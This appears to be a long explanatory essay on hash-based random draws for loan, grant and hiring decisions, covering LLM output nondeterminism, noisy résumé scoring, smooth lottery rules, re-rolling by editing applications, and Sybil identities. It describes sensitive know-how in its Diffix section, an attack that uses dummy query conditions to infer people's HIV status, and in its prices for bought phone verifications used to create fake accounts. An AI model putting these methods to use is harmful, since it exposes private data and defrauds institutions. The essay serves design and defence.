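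An alternative that may seem simpler is to use the applicant's hash as the random seed when a language model writes the verdict. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each position, it computes a probability for every possible token, and a separate program, the sampler, uses a random number to pick one. The model then computes the next set of probabilities from the text so far. The seed fixes the sampler's random numbers.

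Changing one word of the application slightly changes all of these probabilities. At some position, the same random number then selects a different token, and the text diverges from there. The later random numbers are unchanged, but they now apply to different choices. After a few hundred tokens of reasoning, the verdict may be almost as unpredictable as with a fresh draw. Under the threshold rule, a small change in the application usually causes a small change in $p$, and the answer changes only if $p$ crosses the draw.

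A seeded sampler can also change an applicant's result from yes to no when the model's probability of "yes" rises, even if the model answers with a single "yes" or "no". This can happen because some samplers sort the tokens from most to least likely before choosing. If "yes" has a probability of 0.45, "no" comes first and covers the interval from 0 to 0.55, so a random number of 0.6 gives a yes. If the probability of "yes" rises to 0.55, "yes" comes first and covers that interval instead, so the same 0.6 gives a no.

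Running the same text with the same seed may still produce different answers. Computers round numbers after each addition, so the order of additions matters. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, but subtracting $10^{20}$ from itself and then adding 1 gives 1. In a language model the differences are tiny, but they can change which of two tokens with nearly equal probabilities is chosen, even at a temperature of 0, where the sampler always takes the most likely token. According to *How to Make LLM Output Consistent* (dangquan1402, 2026), a developer's account of building a scoring system, OpenAI introduced a seed setting in late 2023 that is meant to make output repeatable but doesn't guarantee it.

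The same account attributes the variation to graphics chips, which run many calculations in parallel and may finish them in a different order each time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* disputes this common explanation. In its demonstration, a chip multiplies the same two 2,048-by-2,048 matrices 1,000 times and gets exactly the same result each time. Willison (2025), a software developer who summarised the work, quotes its conclusion that the main cause is the changing load on the server. A server processes requests from several users together in a batch, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that batch size affects how the chip splits up long sums. An applicant's answer could therefore depend on how many other people were using the service at the same time.

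Thinking Machines Lab's solution is *batch-invariant* inference, which adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. According to a summary on OpenAI's developer forum, also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, running one prompt 1,000 times produced 80 different texts with the standard software and one with the batch-invariant version.

This repeatability slows the server. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), a server handled eleven requests at once, only one of which needed repeatable output. Batch-invariant processing slowed the whole batch by 56%, to about 415 tokens per second. *LLM-42* proposes checking only the requests that need repeatability and leaving the rest on the fast path. *CoRun* (2026) uses padding to keep the shape of the computation fixed, and works better than *LLM-42* when every request has to be repeatable, as when an institution runs its own server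 only for applications.

None of these methods makes it safe to seed the sampler. They reproduce an answer only if the text, model and software stay the same. When the provider updates the model, the same seed leads to different output. A draw from a keyed hash does not change with the update, so only applicants whose $p$ crosses their draw get a different answer.

*String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025), developed at the Japanese company Sakana AI, instead lets the model produce its own randomness. The prompt tells the model to write a random string and then manipulate it to choose among the options with given probabilities. Some models add up the character codes and take the remainder after dividing by the number of options. Misaki and Akiba prove that the effect of unevenness in the characters fades quickly as the string gets longer. Suppose there are two options and each character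 independently has a 60% chance of an even code. After ten characters, the probability that the sum is even differs from one half by only $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.2^{10}$, or about one in 20 million.

They measured the gap between intended and actual frequencies by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two match.

| Model and task | Ordinary prompt | With a random string |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, two options with unequal probabilities | 0.117 | 0.010 |
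| DeepSeek-R1, two options with unequal probabilities | 0.070 | 0.002 |
| DeepSeek-V3, nine options with unequal probabilities | 0.297 | 0.045 |
| QwQ-32B, two options with equal probabilities | 0.0024 | 0.0034 |

GPT-4o's value of 0.117 was the same in every repetition, and it is exactly what results when the target is 70 to 30 and a model always gives the likelier answer. The random string brought most models close to their targets. QwQ-32B did slightly worse with it, but the change is small compared with the variation between repetitions.

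The method is good for getting varied answers from a model, but each run produces a new string and therefore a new draw, so a refused applicant can try again. An institution could instead compute the string from the applicant's identity and supply it to the model, but the model would then be doing arithmetic that an ordinary program does faster and without mistakes.

### When the same application gets different scores

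The threshold rule still gets $p$ from a language model, and anything that makes the model's text vary can make $p$ vary too. Suppose the model's $p$ for one application is uniformly distributed between 0.25 and 0.35 across runs, and the applicant's draw is 0.33. A run succeeds if $p$ is above 0.33, which has a probability of $0.02/0.10 = 0.2$. Over ten runs, the chance of at least one yes is $1-0.8^{10}$, or 0.89, so repeated runs again improve her chances even though her draw is fixed.

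She is in an unusually good position to benefit from trying again. An applicant with a draw below 0.25 always gets a yes and one with a draw above 0.35 never does, so only the 10% of applicants with draws in between can gain. Averaged over all draws, the chance of at least one yes in $n$ attempts is the expected maximum of $n$ scores, which is $0.25 + 0.1 \times n/(n+1)$.

| Attempts | Fresh draw each time | Fixed draw, noisy score |
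|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.300 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.325 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.333 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.341 |

However often people apply, their chance never exceeds 0.35, the top of the range. A fixed draw thus limits the damage from score noise to the width of the noise. Whether that limit is tight enough depends on the amount of noise, which can be large in practice.

In June 2026 the parent company of HackerRank, which sells technical hiring tests, published the code of a tool that scores résumés with a language model. Pinggy's *HackerRank Open-Sourced Its ATS* (2026) describes an experiment by the blogger Dan Kinsky, who ran one unchanged résumé through the tool 100 times. The first four scores were 90, 74, 88 and 83, and the full range was 66 to 99. With a cut-off of 85, the résumé would fail about 65% of the time. The tool does not deliberately use chance in its decisions, but an applicant who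 could submit that résumé five times would have about an 88% chance of passing at least once.

The temperature was already low, at 0.1. The default model was small, with about 4 billion parameters, and a larger one may well be steadier. According to *Hiring Agent*, the tool's documentation, a language model extracts each section of the résumé, picks out seven of the candidate's programming projects, and then evaluates the result. This design lets errors build up, since a mistake in extraction can change what the model evaluates. In a separate test from the project's issue tracker, which Pinggy also reports, six runs gave 27, 34, 32, 34, 34 and 30.

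The noise came mostly from matters of judgment. Workera, a company that sells skills assessments, notes that HackerRank's tool gave technical skills 8 out of 10 in 98 of Kinsky's 100 runs. That category works like a checklist, while scoring personal projects requires a judgment about their quality. This is awkward for a fixed draw because randomisation also makes most sense for judgment calls on which competent people disagree. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* reports that other recruitment software also gave identical CVs different scores on different attempts.

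Changing the model can also move scores. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) studied 19,545 applications to a selective American university. They trained two models to predict admission from the same kinds of information, one on a single year of past applications and the other on that year and the year before. The models were about equally accurate and gave almost the same average score, but they put 73.2% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. The average gap was 1.49 tenths, and the rankings differed most for applicants in the middle.

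With a fixed draw, two models with acceptance probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ give an applicant different answers exactly when her draw falls between them, which has probability $|p_1-p_2|$. If each tenth of the ranking added 0.1 to the acceptance probability, replacing one of these models with the other would change the answer for about 15% of applicants. Applicants whose answer changes from refusal to acceptance benefit if they reapply, while those whose answer would change from acceptance to refusal have no reason to reapply.

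In the university's process, this disagreement had little visible effect. Lee and colleagues showed admissions officers one of the two scores at random. Where the scores differed, showing the higher one raised the admission rate by 0.42 percentage points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.21). The data are still consistent with an increase of up to about one percentage point, which would matter because only 5.4% of applicants were admitted overall. The officers also had essays and recommendation letters, and used the score only as a rough guide. Under the threshold rule, no officer weighs the score against other material, so the decision changes whenever the draw falls between the two scores.

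The most direct remedy is to save the first score and reuse it when the same application comes back. In *Is the Reasoning API Deterministic?*, the recruitment software company HrFlow.ai explains that its system similarly saves the result for each pair of candidate and job and returns it when the same pair comes up again. This removes run-to-run noise completely, but the institution has to keep applicants' files, which the keyed hash alone does not require. It also has to decide when an application counts as new. If it kept the first score permanently, an applicant who paid off a debt would gain nothing, but if it rescored after every edit, an applicant could get another try by changing a comma.

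Averaging several runs needs no storage. In the example with scores between 0.25 and 0.35, if the system uses the average of ten runs as $p$, the applicant with a draw of 0.33 has a probability of about 0.0003 of succeeding on each attempt. Her probability of succeeding at least once in ten attempts falls from 0.89 to 0.003. Someone with a draw of 0.305 still has a fair chance on each attempt, because averaging narrows the band of uncertain draws but doesn't eliminate it. Averaging ten runs also takes ten times as much computation, and it doesn't remove a difference between two models.

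To make scores repeatable, the institution has to pin the model version by using the same model, prompt and software for a whole round. This is easier with a model on its own servers than with an outside provider, which may retire a version at short notice. Pinning and batch-invariant inference together ensure that an unchanged application gets exactly the same score each time, though an edited one can still get a different score.

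### How steeply the probability should rise with the score

When the model outputs a score instead of a probability, the institution has to choose a rule for converting the score into a probability. That rule affects how much harm noise in the score can do. Under a strict cut-off, a one-point difference at the threshold changes a certain no to a certain yes.

Research funders that use lotteries often have two cut-offs. They fund every proposal above the upper cut-off, reject those below the lower one, and draw lots with equal chances among the rest. Goldberg and colleagues show how unstable this is with an example of eight proposals and two awards. The best proposal wins outright, and two others each have a one-half chance of the remaining award. If one reviewer gives a fourth proposal one more point, it enters the lottery and its chance jumps from zero to one third.

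They tested two more elaborate designs, one from the Swiss National Science Foundation and one called MERIT, on real reviews. They simulated a lottery for oral presentations among papers at two large machine-learning conferences. Changing one review by one point could change a paper's probability of selection by more than 0.3.

Goldberg and colleagues call a lottery $L$-smooth if a change of $\delta$ in one review changes all applicants' probabilities by at most $L\delta$ in total, with reviews on a scale from 0 to 1. To achieve this, they recommend the *Clipped Linear Lottery*:

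$$p_i = \min\{1, \max\{0, a\,v_i + b\}\}$$

Here $v_i$ is the applicant's score and $a$ is the slope. The constant $b$ makes the probabilities add up to the number of places. The probability is 0 for low scores and 1 for high scores, and rises in a straight line between them. With $a = 2$ and $b = -0.6$, scores of 0.4 and 0.7 give probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8.

If the score is the average of $r$ reviews, a slope of $rL/2$ guarantees smoothness. The formula divides by two because raising one applicant's probability lowers the others' by the same total amount. With five reviews and an $L$ of 0.4, the slope is 1. A reviewer who changes a mark from 0 to 1 then raises the average by 0.2 and the applicant's probability by at most 0.2.

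A gentler slope means that more places go to weaker applicants. For $k$ places and $n$ applicants, Goldberg and colleagues prove that the total loss of quality, compared with simply taking the best $k$, is at most

$$\frac{k\,(1-k/n)}{2Lr}.$$

In the example with five reviews, this is a quarter of the worst-case loss from a pure lottery. They also prove that no equally smooth rule can guarantee a much smaller loss. If one applicant in ten gets a place, the best possible guarantee is at most 10% lower. Their guarantee for the ranking by $u^{1/w}$ with exponential weights is weaker by a factor that grows with the logarithm of $n$. That ranking also gives even the weakest applicant some chance of a place.

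An institution without a fixed number of places can set $b$ in advance, so $p$ depends only on the applicant's own score. The probability that a change in the score alters the decision is then at most the slope times the size of the change.

A straight line is sometimes the wrong choice. If the model already estimates well how many loan officers in 100 would approve, converting that estimate to a straight line would make it match human judgment less closely. Goldberg and colleagues themselves recommend a design like MERIT to funders who want the lottery to reflect uncertainty about which proposals are better.

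A gentle slope also can't make up for very noisy scores. Suppose an employer used HackerRank's tool with an acceptance probability that rises in a straight line from 0 at a score of 50 to 1 at a score of 100. The résumé that scored between 66 and 99 would have a probability between 0.32 and 0.98, and an applicant could still get close to the top of that range by resubmitting it many times. A line flat enough to prevent this would hardly distinguish good résumés from bad ones.

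## Edited applications: what happens when the text enters the hash

So far the hashed message has contained only the applicant identifier and a context label. A designer might want to add the application's text. Suppose a funder rejects a researcher's proposal to study malaria, and she then submits one to study corrosion in bridges. It seems unfair that her bad luck with the first proposal should decide the second. If the hash includes the text, the second proposal gets a new draw without anyone having to decide whether it counts as new.

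The institution may also not know who is applying. Cotter and colleagues' spam filter hashes the message because senders can easily fake an address. A funder that hides names from its reviewers can still have a separate office compute the draws from the names and keep both to itself.

### A comma is enough

In a good hash function, changing one bit of the input flips each bit of the output with a probability of about one half, which is called the *avalanche effect*. If the application's text is part of the input, changing even a comma therefore gives the applicant what is effectively a new draw.

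Hashing "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" with SHA-256 gives a string that begins d7a8fbb3 in base 16. Adding a full stop at the end gives a string that begins ef537f25. The two strings differ in 34 of their first 64 bits. They give draws of 0.842 and 0.935, so a system with an acceptance probability of 0.9 would accept the first version and refuse the second.

An applicant can therefore *re-roll* (get a new draw) by changing something that enters the hash. With an acceptance probability of 0.1, twenty trivial edits give her a chance of $1-0.9^{20}$, or 0.88, of at least one acceptance. She won't run out of edits, because a letter with twenty optional commas has more than a million versions.

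The secret key stops her from searching for a lucky version at home, but she can still submit each version and see the decision.

The damage is clearest when the system refuses someone at an acceptance probability of 0.30 and she then improves her case slightly, to 0.32. If the draw depends only on identity, her refusal rules out a draw below 0.30, so her chance on the second attempt is $0.02/0.70$, or about 0.03. If the text also enters the hash, the edit gives her a new draw and her chance is 0.32. The table gives the chance of acceptance on the second attempt for other changes.

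| Acceptance probability after the edit | Draw from identity only | Text in the hash |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.70 |

When the text is in the hash, adding a comma gives the applicant a new draw with a 0.30 chance of a yes, and improving the application raises that chance by only 0.02. Even an edit that weakens her case is worth submitting. If she improves the application and resubmits it, her chance of at least one yes across both attempts is 0.52, compared with 0.32 if the draw stays fixed.

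Including the text in the hash also harms honest applicants. If someone with a 0.30 chance of approval is granted a loan, and the system reassesses her after she corrects a misspelt street name, she has a 0.70 chance of losing it.

### Noise computed from the wording of a question

Designers of privacy software had a similar problem stopping people from averaging away random noise. Diffix is a program that stands between an analyst and a confidential database. It answers questions such as how many men aged 37 live in a certain postcode, and adds noise to each count to protect individuals. If every request got new noise, the analyst could ask the same question a thousand times and average the answers. Diffix therefore computes the noise from the question, because, as *Diffix-Birch* (2018) puts it, "the same seed produces the same noise sample".

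Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues (2018), in *When the Signal is in the Noise*, describe how this works and how to defeat it. For each condition $C$ in the question, such as "age = 37", Diffix computes

$$\text{seed}_C = \text{hash}(C) \oplus \text{salt}$$

and uses the result to generate a normally distributed number with a standard deviation of 1. It then generates a second number for the same condition from a seed that also includes the user IDs of everyone who matches the whole question. A question with three conditions gets six such numbers, all added to the true count.

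An analyst who wants new noise only has to add a condition that doesn't change who matches. For example, a query for people who are 23 and at least 15 matches the same people as a query for people who are 23, but gets new noise.

Gadotti and colleagues built an attack around such dummy conditions. Suppose the attacker knows enough about Bob to single him out and wants to know whether he has HIV. The attacker asks how many people without HIV share all of Bob's known attributes except one, such as his postcode. He then asks the same question but excludes everyone with Bob's postcode. If Bob has HIV, neither count includes him, so both cover the same people and subtracting one from the other cancels most of the noise. If Bob doesn't have HIV, only the first count includes him, and the noise in the two answers differs.

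One subtraction reveals little, so the attacker repeats the pair of questions with ten different dummy conditions. Bob has HIV if the difference hardly changes, and doesn't if it varies widely.

In tests on four datasets, the attack inferred the secret attribute correctly for 87% to 97% of all people. The best result came from a set of credit card applications, where the secret was whether the applicant had obtained credit. A version that used fewer questions, at most 32 per person, targeted about 55% of the people and was correct for 92% of those. An earlier attack, which varied the questions by leaving out a different known attribute each time, was right only 64% to 69% of the time on the same datasets.

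Part of the weakness is specific to Diffix, whose noise depends on who is in the count and so leaks information about them. A fixed draw has no such dependence. But the dummy conditions serve the same purpose as the added comma, and they were hard to filter out. For a 23-year-old, "at least 15" is redundant by logic, and "not retired" is redundant because of how the world works. Others are redundant because of what the database contains, such as "not aged 15" when it covers only adults. To find them all, Diffix would have to run each question with and without each condition. Deleting "not aged 15" would also reveal to the analyst that the database has no 15-year-olds.

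Diffix's designers acknowledged the earlier attack but replied that the datasets they had examined rarely met its assumptions. The version of the attack that uses dummy conditions checks its assumptions before it guesses, which answers much of that objection. A covering letter can also say the same thing in far more ways than a Diffix query can, because Diffix accepts only a formal query language with a fixed list of operations.

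Storing the noise instead of computing it does not solve the problem if each new text gets its own noise. *RAPPOR* (Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova, 2014) presents a method for collecting statistics from people's computers without learning any one person's answer. It builds on an old survey technique for sensitive questions, such as whether someone is a member of the Communist party. The respondent secretly flips a coin. On tails she tells the truth, and on heads she flips again and answers according to the second flip. She gives the true answer 75% of the time and can always say that her answer came from the coin.

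If the survey repeats the question 100 times with new coins and she answers yes 75 times, the chance that she isn't a member is about one in $10^{24}$. RAPPOR's software therefore produces one noisy answer for each value, stores it, and bases all later reports on it. It also adds new noise to each report, which makes it harder to track a computer by its unchanging stored answer. Someone who collects every report can recover only the stored noisy answer. Google used the method in Chrome to find which homepages malicious software was installing. With daily reports from about 14 million users, it identified 31 unexpected homepage domains.

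This protection depends on the value staying the same, because a new value gets new noise. Erlingsson and colleagues give the extreme example of people who report their age in days. Each day's value is closely related to the last, so over time the reports reveal the true age unless the software stops collecting or adds much more noise. They also warn that people who take part from several accounts or devices get several stored answers. They suggest sharing one stored answer per account, which is a step from hashing the content to hashing the person.

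### Trying to ignore small edits

A designer who wants to keep the text in the hash could try to make the hash ignore edits that don't matter. The simplest approach is to normalise the text, as the system already does with passport numbers, by removing capitals, spaces and punctuation. Adding a comma would then no longer change the hash, but an applicant could still change it by rewriting "I have paid off my car" as "My car is paid off", and any language model can produce a hundred such paraphrases within minutes.

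The institution could have its own language model reduce each application to a standard summary and hash that. But equivalent versions of an application would get the same draw only if their summaries matched exactly, and if the model's output varies from run to run, an applicant could get a new draw without changing anything.

A bank could leave the prose out of the hash and use only structured fields, such as the loan's amount, term and purpose. An applicant could then get a new draw by asking for \$10,001 instead of \$10,000. If the bank rounds amounts to the nearest thousand before hashing, an applicant who would be happy with anything from \$8,000 to \$12,000 still has five amounts to choose from. With terms of three, four or five years, that makes 15 combinations. If her acceptance probability is about 0.3 for each, her chance of at least one acceptance is above 0.99.

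*Similarity hashing* looks more promising, since it gives similar texts similar or identical hashes. Search engines use it to find near-duplicate web pages. One method, MinHash, splits a text into short phrases, for example every run of three consecutive words. It hashes each phrase and keeps only the smallest value. For two texts with phrase sets $A$ and $B$, the probability that they have the same smallest value is

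$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

the number of phrases they share divided by the number that occur in either. This is because the smallest value is equally likely to come from any of the phrases in the two texts together, and the texts agree only if it comes from a phrase they share.

A letter of 500 words has 498 three-word phrases. Replacing one word in the middle changes three of them, so the two versions share 495 of 501 phrases and have the same smallest hash value with a probability of about 0.99. If the system computes the draw from this value, one small edit will rarely change the draw. But an applicant who replaces every third word puts a new word in every phrase and almost certainly gets a new draw. A full paraphrase has nearly the same effect.

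SimHash, another method, hashes each word separately and sets each bit of the output to the value that most of the word hashes have at that position. An edit changes a bit only where the counts of 1s and 0s were nearly equal, but in a 64-bit output, a few positions are usually that close. For a text of 300 different words with equal weight, replacing one word changes at least one of the 64 bits about three times in four. Using only the first 8 bits reduces this to about one time in six, but an applicant who keeps replacing words would still get a new draw after about six edits on average.

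Better engineering can slow re-rolling but can't prevent it. Any text can be turned into any other through small edits, such as changing one word at a time. If the first and last texts have different draws, at least one edit along the way must change the draw. A draw that no small edit changes is therefore the same for all texts, so there is no reason to include the text in the hash.

The institution could instead save the first submission with its draw and give the old draw to anything that resembles it. If it compares each new version only with the previous one, an applicant can change the text gradually until nothing of the original remains. Comparing with all earlier versions prevents this, but a thorough rewrite still counts as new. Giving the first draw to everything the same person submits later stops re-rolling, but the institution has to recognise the person. If it can do that, hashing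 the identifier alone gives the same protection without storing anyone's letters.

### Fixing the text before the random number exists

A draw computed from the application can be safe once nobody can edit the text. In 2012 ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, received 1,923 applications for new endings such as ".security" and wanted to evaluate them in batches of about 500. To decide the order, it planned a contest called digital archery, in which applicants chose a target time and tried to click as close to it as possible. Several firms offered to do the clicking for a fee.

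In ICANN's *Re* (2012), an email thread from one of its advisory committees, Evan Leibovitch proposed an alternative based on a *checksum*, a hash that serves to identify a file:

1. Compute a checksum of every application received and publish the list.
2. Generate a random checksum at a public event.
3. Put the 500 applications whose checksums are numerically closest to the random one into the first batch.

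Leibovitch argued that nobody could manipulate an entry, because the applications were already on file. The method would probably have worked even if applicants had known about it in advance. Editing an application before the deadline would have changed its checksum, but nobody could have known which checksums would win.

Alan Greenberg, another participant, believed that a random number would make the procedure an illegal lottery under California law. A third participant wanted to see the argument for this, which she attributed to ICANN's legal staff. Leibovitch then suggested replacing the random number with a checksum of the first pages of all the applications, joined into one document.

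In *Re*, the continuation of that thread (Greenberg and Leibovitch, 2012), Greenberg thought applicants could have exploited this version if ICANN had announced it beforehand. Leibovitch replied that they would have needed to know the contents of all the other applications. That would have stopped ordinary applicants, but not an insider who could see every file and make the last change. With 500 places in the first batch for 1,923 applications, the insider would have needed to try about four versions of an application on average to get it in. A random number generated after the deadline would also prevent this.

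ICANN did not adopt the checksum. It suspended digital archery on 23 June, according to Mondaq's *gTLDs Application Process Derailed* (2012). CDRinfo, a technology news site, reported that ICANN then planned to set the order by lottery.

Leibovitch's method works because there is one deadline and one selection. A lender that decides applications as they arrive can't wait for a public event, and a refused applicant can file again the next day. Even in a round with one deadline, an applicant who can file several applications gets several checksums, so the institution still has to limit entries per person.

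ICANN let applicants ask to change an application after filing it, and drew up seven criteria for judging each request. An institution with fixed draws could similarly use human judgment. The draw would depend on the identifier and a project number, and an official would issue a new number only if the applicant proposed something materially different, so the researcher who turned from malaria to bridges could get a new draw.

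An official would catch many cosmetic edits that would change a hash, but would miss some. Suppose one cosmetic change in ten passes as a new project. An applicant with an acceptance probability of 0.3 then has a 0.03 chance of success per request, and a chance of about 0.46 over twenty requests. A limit on requests would reduce this, but it would also affect people who really have several projects. The official would also gain the power to grant second chances, so somebody would have to check those rulings. An identity-only draw seems better for most loans and benefits, where a second application usually concerns the same need.

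### Edits that raise the score

Keeping the text out of the hash stops edits from changing the draw. Edits can still change the acceptance probability. Some should, such as adding a forgotten payslip, but others only make the same facts sound better.

Cohen, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *Two Tickets are Better than One*, measured the effect of such polishing. They asked eight language models to improve technology résumés without adding facts, then scored the results against job advertisements with an open-source program that compares wording. GPT-4o raised the scores of 75% of 520 résumés, while Mixtral-8x7B, a weaker model, raised the scores of half. For one product manager job, the stronger models raised unqualified candidates' scores to the level of qualified candidates' unedited résumés. A second rewrite by the same model changed little.

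Suppose the system refuses an applicant whose acceptance probability is 0.30, and a rewrite raises it to 0.36. With an identity-only draw, her chance on the second attempt is about 0.09. If a second rewrite adds as little as Cohen and colleagues found, further polishing will soon stop improving her chances. With the text in the hash, her chance after the first rewrite would be 0.36, and each further rewrite would give her another draw. Even Mixtral's rewrites would help her, since any change to the text produces a new draw.

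Cohen and colleagues are mainly concerned that some candidates have better language models than others. In their *two-ticket scheme*, the employer rewrites every submitted résumé with its own model, scores both versions and keeps the higher score. This helps candidates who couldn't afford a good model and makes little difference to those who already used one.

They tested the scheme by giving half the candidates GPT-4o and the other half no language model. The employer also used GPT-4o, and set the pass mark so that almost no unqualified candidate passed. Among qualified project managers, the share who passed rose from 11% to 14%, and the gap between the two halves fell from 10 percentage points to 5. Among qualified designers, the share rose from 22% to 38% and the gap fell from 27 points to 1. When the disadvantaged half had GPT-4o-mini instead of no model, the gap started at no more than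 4 points and hardly changed.

The proof that the scheme narrows the gap assumes that the best pass mark is the same with and without the employer's rewrite. In the experiment, it rose slightly, from 84.3 to 86.1 out of 100 in one set of runs. Cohen and colleagues also prove that if the employer repeats the rewrite many times, using a model at least as good as any candidate's, the outcome quickly converges to one that doesn't depend on which model the candidate used. Both proofs assume that rewriting changes the style but not the facts. The researchers found no invented facts in the outputs they inspected, but they did not inspect all of them.

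An institution could combine this scheme with a fixed draw by using the higher of the two acceptance probabilities as $p$. It would have to save its rewrite or make it repeatable, just as with scores. Taking the higher probability also raises the average, so the system would approve more people than intended unless it were recalibrated. If an applicant inflates their salary, the institution's model will polish that claim too, so someone still has to check payslips.

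## Extra identities and the cost of checking who applies

When the draw depends only on the applicant identifier, applicants can't get a new draw by editing the application, but they can by applying under another identifier. Computer scientists use the term *Sybil identity* for an extra identity that one person uses to be counted as several people. The term comes from a 1973 book about a woman with multiple personalities. The number of Sybil identities people use depends largely on their price.

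### What another identity is worth

Different identifiers have independent draws. An applicant who holds $k$ identities, each with an acceptance probability of $p$, gets at least one yes with probability $1-(1-p)^k$, the same as with $k$ fresh draws.

Suppose one approval is worth $V$ to her and a second would be worth nothing. If she already holds $k$ identities, another one helps only if all of those fail and the new one succeeds. At a price of $c$, it is worth buying as long as

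$$V\,p\,(1-p)^k > c.$$

If $V$ is \$10,000, $p$ is 0.2 and each extra identity costs \$50, the applicant will hold seventeen identities, including her own, because the seventeenth is worth about \$56 to her and the eighteenth about \$45. Her chance of approval rises from 0.2 to 0.98. The second identity is worth \$1,600 to her, so she would keep to one only if an extra identity cost more than that.

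| Price of another identity | Identities worth holding | Chance of at least one yes |
|---|---|---|
| \$0.26 | 41 | above 0.99 |
| \$50 | 17 | 0.98 |
| \$500 | 7 | 0.79 |
| \$1,000 | 4 | 0.59 |
| \$1,600 or more | 1 | 0.20 |

This calculation assumes that she buys all her identities before she learns any result, as she must in a round with a single deadline. If the lender answers each application immediately, she can buy them one at a time. After each refusal, the next identity has a 0.2 chance of winning \$10,000, so it is worth \$2,000 regardless of how many have failed. At \$50 each, she will keep buying until one succeeds. That takes five identities on average, and the four extra ones cost her \$200. The price would have to exceed $Vp$, or \$2,000, to deter her.

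Applications under false identities are often weaker because they lack a credit history or an employment record. If the applicant's acceptance probability under a second identity is only 0.05, that identity is worth \$400 to her before the deadline instead of \$1,600. An institution that bases $p$ on records that are hard to fake is therefore already partly protected. It has less protection against a fraudster who can use every approval, for example to take out several loans and repay none. Each identity is worth $Vp$ to him, however many he already has, so he has no reason to stop at seventeen.

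### Why an institution cannot simply test strangers

Checking documents is slow and intrusive, but tests that an institution could run itself to tell people apart work only under very demanding conditions, as Douceur proved in *The Sybil Attack* (2002). He was writing about peer-to-peer networks, in which computers that know nothing about one another share tasks such as storing files. Keeping three copies of a file with three members is safer than keeping one only if the members are three different machines.

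In Douceur's model, a machine's only information about other machines comes from the messages they send. If no trusted authority vouches for them, two names can be shown to belong to different machines only through a task that one machine could not do alone. One such task is a puzzle in which the tester sends each name a different random number and asks for additional text that, when joined to the number and hashed, gives a result ending in a certain number of zero bits. Each extra zero bit doubles the work of finding an answer, but checking an answer takes a single hash.

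The puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest machine to solve, so a machine with ten times as much computing power can solve ten puzzles in the same time and pass for ten machines. The equivalent test for loan applicants would be a fee, a queue or a tedious task, and anyone with ten times the money or spare time of the poorest applicant could pass it ten times.

The tester must also examine everyone at once. Otherwise, an attacker can pass the test under one name, then reuse the same computing power to pass it under the next, and so create as many identities as he likes. A lender that takes applications all year has this problem. Douceur found a partial exception for storage. The tester can give each machine a large amount of data to keep and later ask for random excerpts. This ties up the disk permanently, but then the machine can do little else.

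The network could also accept any name that $q$ existing members vouch for. Then $q$ colluding members could vouch for unlimited invented names, and a smaller group could do the same if it had enough computing power to create the missing members first. Even a weak attacker working alone can get several names accepted if honest members test newcomers at different times. He presents one name to the first $q$ members, a second name to the next $q$, and so on. With 1,000 honest members and five needed to vouch for each newcomer, he gets 200 names accepted.

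Douceur concluded that a network without an authority would need members with nearly equal resources, simultaneous tests coordinated across the whole system, and more members vouching for each newcomer than there are attackers. He considered this unrealistic on a large scale. He also pointed out that many networks depend on an authority implicitly. A network that identifies machines by their internet addresses depends on whoever assigns the addresses, and a lender that counts phone numbers depends on the phone companies in the same way.

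An authority doesn't eliminate the problem of extra identities. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur gave no method for the authority to ensure that each person gets only one identity. In practice this takes manual or in-person work, and the authority also has to find and cancel lost and stolen identities.

The proof does not rule out deterring extra identities by making them too expensive to be worthwhile. A plain application fee is a poor way to do this because everyone has to pay it. In the example with one deadline, the fee would have to be \$1,600, while an honest application is worth only \$2,000 on average. Identity documents are more useful because the first one costs an honest person little, but a second one is hard to get.

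### Choosing an identifier

Phone numbers can be cheap identifiers. Many websites text new users a code to confirm that they have a working number, and vendors sell access to numbers that can receive the code. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, the average price of one verification in the year to July 2025 was \$4.93 in Japan, \$3.24 in Australia, \$0.26 in the United States, \$0.10 in Britain and \$0.08 in Russia. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo identification. Even at the Japanese price, the applicant in the example would find it worthwhile to hold 27 identities.

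When the researchers used purchased numbers to verify American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and over 90% of the time with another. Much of the difference came from the type of number, because platforms have learned to block many virtual numbers but can hardly tell a number on a physical SIM card from an ordinary customer's. Even if four in five attempts failed and the vendor gave no refunds, a working American number would cost little more than a dollar.

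Accounts that have already passed an identity check are also for sale. *SecuritySnack*, published by the security data vendor DomainTools, describes a Chinese-language wholesaler of TikTok accounts that advertises some as having completed China's real-name registration. If an institution relies on somebody else's "verified" label, its applicants may therefore be able to buy one.

The table compares seven possible identifiers. A *personhood credential* is a digital certificate that an issuer gives each person only once. It lets the holder prove they are a real person without giving their name.

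| Identifier | How many one person can have | How to get another | How long it lasts | Who lacks one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | No practical limit | Usually free | As long as the owner keeps it | People who are not online |
| Phone number | Many | About \$0.08 to \$4.93 per verification | May change with the provider or country | People who share a phone or have none |
| Payment card | Several | Often free from a bank | Until the card expires or is lost | People without a bank account |
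| Passport | Usually one per citizenship | Renewal, a second citizenship or forgery | Usually up to ten years | Many people who do not travel |
| National number | Normally one per country | Fraud, or using someone else's | Usually for life | Foreigners, and people in countries without one |
| Face or iris | One face, two irises | Another person's help, or a fake | Irises change little, faces age | People who refuse or whom the scanner cannot read |
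| Personhood credential | One per issuer | Another issuer, or another person's help | Depends on what happens after a loss | Most people at present |

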